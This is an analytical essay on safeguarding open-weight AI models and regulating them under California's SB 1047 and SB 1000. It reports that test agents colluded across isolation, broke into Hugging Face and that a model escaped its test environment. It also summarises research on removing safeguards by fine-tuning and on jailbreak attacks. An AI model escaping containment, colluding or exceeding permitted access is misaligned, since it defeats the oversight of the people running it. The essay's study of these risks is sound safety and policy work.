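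Inventors of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues know of no defence that has withstood more than several hundred training steps when other people tested it. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but inventors' tests of their own defences still deserve some suspicion.

A more recent result questions the assumption behind these defences that an attacker has to add knowledge to the model. A model trained on much of the internet may already contain the dangerous material, in which case the attacker only has to get it out. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested protected models with well-known strategies that needed no fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose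 from less than 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. The wide range suggests that some combinations of defence and attack did much better than others. A developer who had tested only against fine-tuning would have missed the problem.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If hidden knowledge is the problem, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology.

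The team filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The team then used a small language model, which it had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to choose which of the rest to discard. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation for training. The team also made a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the blocklist caught. This removed a little over 8 per cent of the main training data, which must have included a lot of harmless biology.

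The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. However, anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, and the team had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on that version, and filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

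The team then ran a test that matters more for open weights, fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted learning it, while the best defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes harmful text. It had worked about as well as filtering before anyone modified the weights, but it quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles. An honest user, such as a company adapting a model to its own documents, could therefore disable a safeguard without knowing it.

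The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training text, because the biology texts and test questions they used had cost another team over 200,000 dollars, and real weapons knowledge would presumably be harder to collect. Their guess is plausible, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need. *Deep Ignorance* has the same two lead authors as the survey by Casper and colleagues, so the survey's favourable view of filtering is not independent confirmation.

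The method also failed when the team gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, because the model could use it. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the passage may not need the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

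Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. It is also unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, since attackers and network defenders use the same knowledge.

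Evidence from a commercial release is less encouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They found little difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. But the comparison mostly tests the effect of halving some datasets, which is much less drastic than what *Deep Ignorance* tested, and a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it.

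Bengio and colleagues say that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities. This fairly summarises the biology experiment, but developers of much larger models can't assume that the factor of ten will hold.

### Removable modules

Filtering virology out of a model's training data keeps the model from helping terrorists, but also from helping vaccine laboratories. Training a separate model for each group of customers is too expensive. In his reply to the industry letter, Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer.

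Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the network gets one large core and several small modules, one per sensitive subject. If $x$ is the layer's input, its output is

$$h = E_{\text{core}}(x) + m_{1}E_{1}(x) + m_{2}E_{2}(x) + \dots$$

where each $m$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, every text carries a label. When the network reads a virology paper, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the core learns from it only some of the time (in the main experiment, half the time). When it reads ordinary text the core always learns, and occasionally a random module joins in, so that the core works well with or without modules. What the network learns about virology ends up mostly in the virology module.

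A closed provider could then switch the virology module on for vaccine researchers and off for everyone else. For an open release, the developer would delete the module from the file, so a downloader couldn't turn it back on and would have to teach the model virology again.

Roland and colleagues judge a GRAM model by how far into training an ordinary model would have performed equally well. Suppose an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and a GRAM model without its virology module predicts the next word of virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000. The GRAM model's "compute ratio" on virology is then 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for knowledge the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for knowledge the developer wants to remove.

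The first tests used a tiny model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. With one topic's module switched on, the model averaged 0.95 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On one topic it was supposed to forget, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. At a ratio of 0.61 the topic is far from forgotten, especially since improvement slows as training goes on and the last 40 per cent of the steps may add little. Roland and colleagues think that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to the forgotten topic, and that larger models will show a wider gap. The gap did widen between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

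They then trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and it did better than filtering when the team removed the labels from half of the training data. On the subjects the models were supposed to forget, where a lower score is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85, because the filtered model had trained on unlabelled virology papers. Real datasets contain a lot of unlabelled and mislabelled text, so handling missing labels well may be GRAM's main advantage.

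As a safeguard for published weights, GRAM has been tested against a much weaker attack than filtering has. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they say this represents a limited attacker. They don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would mix the separated knowledge back together. They also measured only how well the models predict text, not whether anyone could do something dangerous with them. Where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them by any method.

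A simpler approach did nearly as well in the same experiments. The team trained a core model on filtered data, then used LoRA to add knowledge of each sensitive subject. A developer could publish the core model and keep the additions private. GRAM worked better when several subjects were switched on together, which matters more to a closed provider than to someone who only wants to publish a safe model.

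Two papers from 2026 continue the work on removable parts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* uses the same routing idea against unwanted behaviour, which filtering handles badly, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token.

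### Attacking the model before release

Before the release of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues, all OpenAI employees, tested what an attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker had good engineers, relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first made a version that almost never refused requests but was otherwise equally capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and did the same for hacking.

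Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of ability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to make a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below that level. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the company's other biology tests. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

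The team also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download. The team's modified version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, and scored three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release added a little to what was already available. They modified only their own model, so they probably underestimated its competitors and overestimated the difference. Comparing each release with existing models can also miss cumulative risk, because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, many releases that each add a little risk can add up to a lot.

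METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI carried out five of those. The sixth was to set clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders can check how OpenAI attacked its model, but they can't tell how close the result came to the thresholds.

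The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only what OpenAI could finish in 14 working days, and did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI approved METR's text before publication and had one reference to a confidential draft removed, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. The review also did not cover one scenario that is especially relevant to open weights. A biology company might invest heavily in improving the model for legitimate purposes and publish the result, and an attacker with far less money could then build on that improved model.

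Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. The documentation for six of them mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of a deliberately modified version, and none mentioned training against tampering. Developers may have done more than they wrote down, and the survey doesn't cover releases after October 2025, such as GLM-5.3.

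### Delaying release and tracing copies

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and try to make up for the control a developer loses by publishing them. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group first, then to a larger one, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. This takes little besides time, and it would have helped with a problem like GPT-4o's, which outsiders noticed only after the update. In more elaborate versions, users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest, but these are slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encryption could let people run a model without seeing its weights, but so far it can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b.

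A developer can't see what happens to its model after releasing the weights, but it can add a watermark, a recognisable pattern hidden in the weights or the model's behaviour, so that investigators can tell where a copy came from. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging two models can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights directly to see whether one descends from the other, but checking all of Hugging Face that way would take millions of comparisons. These methods don't prevent harm, but they could help investigators find out which release contributed to it.

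### Closed models also fail

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch what its models do, but this does not guarantee that it stays in control. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

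Once OpenAI knew, it could act on the models themselves. It moved to contain the agents and later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported.

An open-weights developer has fewer options after an incident like the reported escape of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from its test environment. Filtering biology out of the training data would not have prevented the escape, because the problem was the model's behavior rather than its knowledge. If the cause lies in the weights, every downloaded copy has the same tendency. Moonshot can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

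## Which safety requirements can an open-weights developer meet?

Before it publishes the weights, an open-weights developer can do everything a closed developer can. Afterwards, it controls only the copies it runs itself. It can therefore fully meet requirements that apply before release and at least partly meet most of those that apply later. The only requirement it cannot meet at all is recalling copies that other people have already downloaded.

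| Duty | Can the developer meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Fully | It holds every copy, and can test modified versions as well |
| Documentation | Fully, for its own model | It knows how it built the model, but not what others will make from it |
| Safeguards | Partly | It can train them into the weights but can't stop people removing them |
| Protection of the weights from theft | Fully, until release | After release there is nothing left to steal |
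| Monitoring of use | Partly | It sees only the copies it hosts |
| Incident reporting | Fully, for incidents it hears about | It has no view of the rest |
| Withdrawal or shutdown | Partly | It can close its own service and download page, but other people's copies keep working |
| Liability for harm | It can pay, but can't always avoid owing | That depends on whether the law requires fault |

The table shows what a developer with money and staff can do. A graduate student who fine-tunes a Qwen model controls every copy of the new version until uploading it, but can't hire specialists to test whether it helps people make weapons. The student would have the same problem with a closed model. Legislators can address this by applying a duty only to large or expensive models, open or closed.

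### Testing, monitoring and reporting

California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, is a good test of these answers because legislators rewrote it in response to complaints that open-weights developers couldn't comply. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than 100 million dollars of computing to train. It targeted "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least 500 million dollars of damage.

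Before training such a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives. The protocol had to explain in detail how the tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning, access to new tools, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A developer can do all of this while it still holds every copy of the model, and OpenAI did much of it voluntarily for gpt-oss.

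In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance objected to an earlier draft of the bill. The Alliance's members include IBM, Meta and Hugging Face, and several have a commercial interest in open models. Under that draft, a model counted as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The Alliance argued that fine-tuning could introduce almost any capability, so hardly any model would pass. The Alliance is right that nobody can test every modification, but the final bill required only reasonable care in the evaluation.

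Even a testing requirement can be impossible to meet if it falls due before the model is trained. The same draft offered an exemption to developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training began, that their model would not have a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model before testing it. That objection to the exemption was sound, but the Chamber exaggerated when it said the bill would prevent developers from training frontier models at all. They could have accepted the full duties instead. The exemption was equally impractical for closed models, and legislators deleted it.

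Open-weights developers often can't monitor how their models are used. When Amazon runs a DeepSeek model on Bedrock, Amazon can see the requests and DeepSeek can't, so a monitoring duty makes more sense for Amazon. SB 1047 would have placed similar duties on operators of large data centres. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and internet addresses, and be able to shut down the machines. These rules would have missed most people who modify open models, because a person can remove a model's refusals on a single rented server. The smallest data centre the bill covered could perform $10^{20}$ operations per second, and would have needed about twelve days at full speed to reach the bill's computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

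SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. An open-weights developer can meet that deadline because it depends on when the developer learns of the incident. But under such a rule, a developer that never looks for incidents will rarely have any to report. A legislature could also require developers to keep a public address for incident reports and to read what arrives, which even a small laboratory can do.

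### Reasonable steps or a guaranteed result

Whether a developer can comply often depends on whether the law's wording creates a duty of conduct or a duty of result. Lawyers use the first term for a duty to take certain steps and the second for a duty to achieve a certain outcome. A surgeon has a duty of conduct to operate competently, and she hasn't broken it merely because the patient dies. A courier who promises a parcel by Friday has a duty of result and must deliver it by then.

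Let $a$ be what the developer does, $u$ what everybody else does with the model, and $H(a,u)$ the harm that follows. If the law requires the developer to keep the harm below some level $h$, the developer can be certain of complying only if

$$\text{there is an } a \text{ such that } H(a,u) \le h \text{ for every } u.$$

A duty of conduct requires only that the developer act reasonably, regardless of what users do with the model. Meeting a duty of result also depends on what users do, and a closed provider has some influence over that, while an open-weights developer has almost none. If the model is dangerous enough, the developer may be able to guarantee the result only by keeping the weights private.

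An open-weights developer can meet a requirement to take reasonable care to prevent anyone from using its model to cause a critical harm. It can filter its training data, test the model with its own attacks, and publish only if the results are reassuring. A requirement to prevent all such use, however, may amount to a ban on publishing.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and runs a fund that invests in AI companies, objected to SB 1047 as if it contained the first kind of duty. In June 2024 he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that the bill could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause the listed harms, and that no developer can practically ensure this never happens. Like Howard, he was right that nobody can guarantee this, but the early June draft required "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean full or practical certainty. By August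 legislators had replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

The final bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The result of the comparison would have depended on which developers a court chose. Compared with closed developers, an open-weights developer would have seemed to have a poor protocol because it lacked filters and account bans. If the court had considered only other open-weights developers, the standard might have been low, since Casper and colleagues found that few of them report testing modified versions of their models. An open-weights developer can meet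 a duty of conduct like this one, but the duty may require little where current practice is poor.

### The shutdown duty

Open-weights developers were most alarmed by the bill's requirement that they be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The AI Alliance took this to mean they would need a switch that could stop a model and all its derivatives. It complained that the bill did not explain how a shutdown would work once third parties had downloaded the model. No open model of the size covered by the bill existed at the time, but the Alliance thought the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level.

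The draft of early June 2024 was already narrower than this. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reprints it. The draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large data centre. Read literally, this included a stranger's copy on a rented cluster, which the original developer can't switch off. The draft made an exception for models received under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. That seems to describe a standard open licence, which anyone can accept. The Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret and insufficient.

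Legislators then rewrote the definition twice. The June amendments limited the shutdown to derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded ordinary downloads because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. But the definition still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final bill applied the limit there too. The Assembly committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

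A company like Mistral could have complied with the final wording. It would have needed a way to shut down its API, its internal copies and any training in progress, but not the copies on its customers' machines. The amendment made compliance possible by exempting the copies that nobody can supervise from the shutdown requirement. The bill's protection against those copies therefore depended almost entirely on what the developer did before release.

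### When a derivative becomes someone else's responsibility

A separate set of rules decided who answered for a fine-tuned model. The bill changed on this point as well.

| | Draft of early June 2024 | Amendments of 18 June | Final bill, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a shutdown had to reach | Those held by the original developer or a data-centre operator, except under some standard licences | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Models and derivatives the developer controls |
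| Fine-tuning that made a new developer responsible | More than 25 per cent of the original computation | At least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations | At least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, costing more than 10 million dollars |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

The early draft exempted derivatives from most requirements but did not specify that someone else had to own them. The Assembly committee noticed that a developer could have copied its own model to other hardware and called the copy an exempt derivative. The June amendments closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. This gave open-weights developers a new reason to object, because they would be responsible for derivatives made by strangers.

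For a model trained with exactly $10^{26}$ operations, the new fine-tuning threshold was 30 per cent of the original computation. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much fine-tuning. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The committee responded by letting a new state body adjust the thresholds from 2027.

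Another calculation shows how rarely anyone would have crossed the line. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. For a model with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, the threshold corresponds to

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{25}}{6 \times 55 \times 10^{9}} \approx 9 \times 10^{13}$$

tokens, or about 90 trillion. That is 300,000 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. Practically everyone who modifies an open model would have stayed below the threshold, including the people most likely to modify it for harmful purposes.

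The final bill protected small fine-tuners. Anyone who spent 10 million dollars or less on computing for fine-tuning did not count as a developer and had none of a developer's duties. However, the legislature also put this threshold in the definition of a derivative, where it made little sense. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost *more* than 10 million dollars. If $10^{26}$ operations cost 100 million dollars, then 10 million dollars buys $10^{25}$, so this clause would have covered only fine-tuning that used between $10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

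Someone who spent 200 dollars fine-tuning away a model's refusals would not have made a "covered model derivative" under that clause, or under the clause on other modifications, which excluded fine-tuning. A further clause did cover copies combined with other software. The gap was probably a drafting error, since cheap modifications matter in the rest of the bill, which required developers to test for them. A court might well have corrected it. Still, the bill's text was less clear than either side assumed about fine-tuning, the most common way of modifying an open model.

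### Objections that remained

The AI Alliance asked for three changes to the bill and got roughly one. It wanted duties to apply only where developers have control, and legislators accepted this for shutdown and for reporting incidents that affect derivatives. Legislators deleted the exemption that the Alliance wanted made workable, and they did not add the separate open-source exceptions it wanted throughout the bill.

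The main remaining objection concerned other people's modifications. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a Fortune editorial, quoted in a forum post by conciselyverbose, that holding the original developer liable for any modified model would "force developers to pull back and act defensively". She thought academic research would suffer because companies would share fewer models. She overstated the liability, because a large enough fine-tuning run did transfer responsibility. But as the calculation above shows, very few runs would have been large enough, so her description was close to the practical effect that legislators seem to have intended.

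Her objection is weaker about what developers would have been liable for. The bill let California's attorney general sue over violations, and harm alone was not a violation. A developer that had taken reasonable care, followed its protocol and released a model without unreasonable risk would have owed nothing under the bill, even if a stranger later used a derivative in an attack. The definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If that computation cost 100 million dollars, the maximum penalty would be 10 million dollars for the first violation and 30 million for each later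 one, and the court could add damages.

Besides requiring reasonable care, the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This rule is harder to defend as a pure duty of conduct, because a developer could have tested conscientiously, reached the wrong conclusion and still broken it. A developer could always comply by not publishing, but a cautious company might have kept a harmless model private because it couldn't be sure how a court would later judge the risk. Whether the rule is justified despite this depends on how likely critical harms are and how much society gains from the models that companies would hold back.

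Some of the bill's duties had no obvious end for an open model. A developer had to keep its safety protocol and test records for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years, and file a yearly statement of compliance while the model remained in use. A closed provider can end these periods by shutting down its service, but an open-weights developer can't be sure that everyone has stopped using its model, and the bill did not specify whether taking down the official download would be enough. Keeping records costs little, but the bill also required a yearly independent audit, which would be a real expense for a company that had moved on to other models. Ending these duties a fixed period after the developer's last upload would solve the problem.

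The bill also voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability for a violation to people in exchange for using its products. Most open licences broadly disclaim liability. A developer could have kept that disclaimer, but couldn't have relied on it if it had broken the law itself. This seems fair for a developer that skipped its tests, and courts could still have held the attacker responsible as well under other laws.

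### SB 1000 and irrevocable licences

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put hidden, machine-readable marks in the images, video and audio that their systems generate, so that people can check where the content came from. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a bill called SB 1000 amended the act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026. The amendments removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. This seems to include a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned image model.

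Under the older version of the act, a provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that licensees keep the marking capability, and had to revoke the licence if it knew that a licensee had removed it. The licensee then had to stop using the system. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), SB 1000 as it stood on 9 June would require the provider to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, but within 72 hours instead of 96. The provider would have no duty to monitor or investigate what licensees do.

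About two weeks later, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking for further changes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face host other people's models, so they have a commercial stake in how easily developers can publish. The coalition argued that a duty to revoke licences is incompatible with open licensing, because people can safely build on each other's work only if licences are perpetual and irrevocable. If a developer had to cancel one company's licence, others who had built on that company's work might no longer know whether they could use what they had made.

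Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied that GitHub had misrepresented how free-software licences work, and that the systems in question weren't free software anyway. The licences partly support the first point. Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, permissions are irrevocable only if the user meets its conditions, and a user who breaks them can lose the licence. "Irrevocable" there means that the author can't withdraw the permissions just by changing their mind.

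But the coalition's case is stronger for models released under permissive licences. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, grants an irrevocable copyright licence and has no condition about marking AI-generated content. A developer that has already published an image model under Apache 2.0 therefore has no contractual ground for revoking a user's licence for removing the marks. The developer could add such a condition to the licence for its next model, but it would lose the convenience of a standard licence that companies already understand, and the model might no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people be free to use and modify a system for any purpose.

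The amended clause would require little of most developers who publish their weights, because they can't identify someone who downloads a model anonymously and wouldn't have to try. TechNet, a technology industry association, told the Assembly committee that the June version left developers responsible for policing their customers' compliance, and asked for duties that apply directly to licensees. Developers should check the details against the enacted text, because lawmakers were still receiving proposals for the same section in August, including one from WITNESS (2026).

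Open-weights developers can meet the marking duty because it is limited. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that the enacted law requires providers to include the marks only "to the extent technically feasible". A developer can make its image model mark everything it generates by default, even though a skilled user could disable the marking. If the law had required marking that nobody could ever disable, publishing the weights would be close to illegal.

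A developer can also meet a requirement to revoke a licence without achieving the requirement's purpose. If the licence allows it, the developer can send a notice to a company that has removed the marks, and the company then has no legal right to use the model. But the notice doesn't delete the file or put the marks back. The coalition proposed following a European code of practice instead, which lets developers meet their obligation by telling users in the documentation what to do. That is easier to comply with, but it gives a developer no reason to act when it knows that a particular company is distributing a version without the marks. The coalition answers that the law already covers such a company directly, which is true as long as the authorities can find the company and it does business in California.

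## What does equal treatment of open and closed models require?

People who want open and closed models treated equally can mean at least four things by it, and a release that passes under one meaning can fail under another. The final text of SB 1047 shows the difficulty. Its shutdown duty had the same wording for everyone, but a closed developer would have had to be able to stop every copy of its model, and an open-weights developer only the copies it controlled. Whether that counts as equal treatment depends on what the law is supposed to equalise:

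- The duties. Every developer has to do the same listed things, such as testing the model, filtering its answers and watching for abuse.
- The threshold and the tests. Every model above a certain level of ability goes through the same tests, and models below it don't.
- The remaining risk. Every release has to stay under the same limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and developers choose how to get there.
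- The burden. Compliance costs every developer about the same, whether in money, as a share of its budget or in lost business.

### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a new model would cause 100 units of expected harm if released without safeguards. Expected harm is the sum of the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the developer keeps the model closed, its refusals, filters and monitoring cut the harm to 5 units. If the developer publishes the weights, refusals are the main safeguard left, and some people remove them, so the harm falls only to 60 units. The government's limit is 10 units.

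In this example, the duties are to test the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter all its answers and monitor all its users. The threshold for testing is 50 units without safeguards, and the equal burden is 5 million dollars of safety work. In the last column of the table, the developer has removed most of the dangerous ability before publishing, reducing the harm to 9.

| What is equal | Closed release (5 units) | Open release (60 units) | Open release without most of the dangerous ability (9 units) |
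|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Passes | Fails, because nobody can filter or monitor every copy | Still fails |
| Threshold and tests | Passes once tested | Passes once tested | Falls below the threshold |
| Remaining risk | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Burden | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Equal duties give the strangest results. The open release fails even after the developer has made it fairly safe, because the list includes filtering and monitoring. If a legislature removed those two duties, the original open release would also pass, with 60 units of harm. A list of duties works only if the legislature correctly predicts which measures will help, and it has to do so for both kinds of release at once.

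An equal testing rule only requires the developer to examine the model, so the open and closed versions of the dangerous model both pass. The government learns how dangerous the model is, but testing doesn't reduce the danger unless somebody acts on the results. The government could add a pass mark for the model without safeguards. Both releases would then fail with 100 units, although the closed one leaves only 5 with its safeguards in place.

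Requiring equal burdens would also allow dangerous open releases. If a closed developer spends only $5 million on safety, a government that insists on equal burdens can't make an open developer spend $40 million, even if its release needs that much to get under the limit. The open release could then do far more harm even though both developers spent the same amount, and the people harmed have no obvious reason to care what the safety work cost.

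Only the limit on remaining risk tracks what safety requirements are for. Let $H$ be the harm without safeguards and $s$ the share of it that the safeguards fail to prevent. A release passes if

$$H \times s \le 10, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad H \le \frac{10}{s}.$$

For the closed release $s$ is 0.05, so the model could do up to 200 units of harm without safeguards and still stay within the limit. For the open release $s$ is 0.6, which lowers that maximum to about 17, so the developer has to remove at least 83 of the original 100 units before publishing. In the table it has removed 85, which leaves 15, and 60 per cent of 15 is 9. Filtering the training data may cheaply remove some kinds of knowledge, as in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, but perhaps not hacking skills or dangerous behaviour.

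The calculation is a little too kind to the closed release. Its 5 units assume that nobody steals the weights, and a thief would get a copy without filters or monitoring. If a theft did as much harm as a publication, and happened with probability $p$, the expected harm would be

$$5(1-p) + 60p = 5 + 55p,$$

which goes over the limit of 10 when $p$ is more than 1 in 11. A government that applies the limit evenly would have to count the risk of theft against closed developers. It would also have to decide whether to count all the remaining harm or only the marginal risk, the part that existing models and tools don't already make possible.

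The limit is hard to apply because nobody can measure expected harm in units. Testers can estimate how much a model helps a novice with a laboratory protocol, but not how many novices will try. For an open release, they also have to guess what strangers will do with the weights for years afterwards. Regulators will probably have to use a few rough levels of risk, and honest experts may disagree about which level a release belongs in. Lists of duties and tests are attractive partly because compliance is easy to check.

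### How courts in the European Union test for equal treatment

The European Court of Justice considered what equal treatment requires of regulation in *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008). A European directive required steel plants to hold a permit and hand in a tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, but it left out chemicals and non-ferrous metals such as aluminium. French steelmakers complained that plastics and aluminium producers emitted the same gas and competed with them for customers.

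The Court began from the principle that a legislature must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, without an objective justification. Whether situations are comparable depends mainly on the purpose of the law. The Court found the three industries comparable because the directive was meant to reduce greenhouse gas emissions cheaply, and every emitter could contribute to that. It did not consider competition between the industries decisive, nor the fact that one emitted much more than another. It also found that the steelmakers were at a disadvantage because they had legal obligations that the other industries did not.

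The steelmakers still lost, because the Court found the difference in treatment justified. Such a difference must rest on an objective and reasonable criterion, serve a legitimate aim of the law and be proportionate to that aim, and the legislature has to show that the criterion exists. The Court allowed the legislature to proceed step by step because the scheme was new and complicated. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, compared with about 10,000 in the whole scheme. Non-ferrous metals had emitted 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with 174.8 million for steel.

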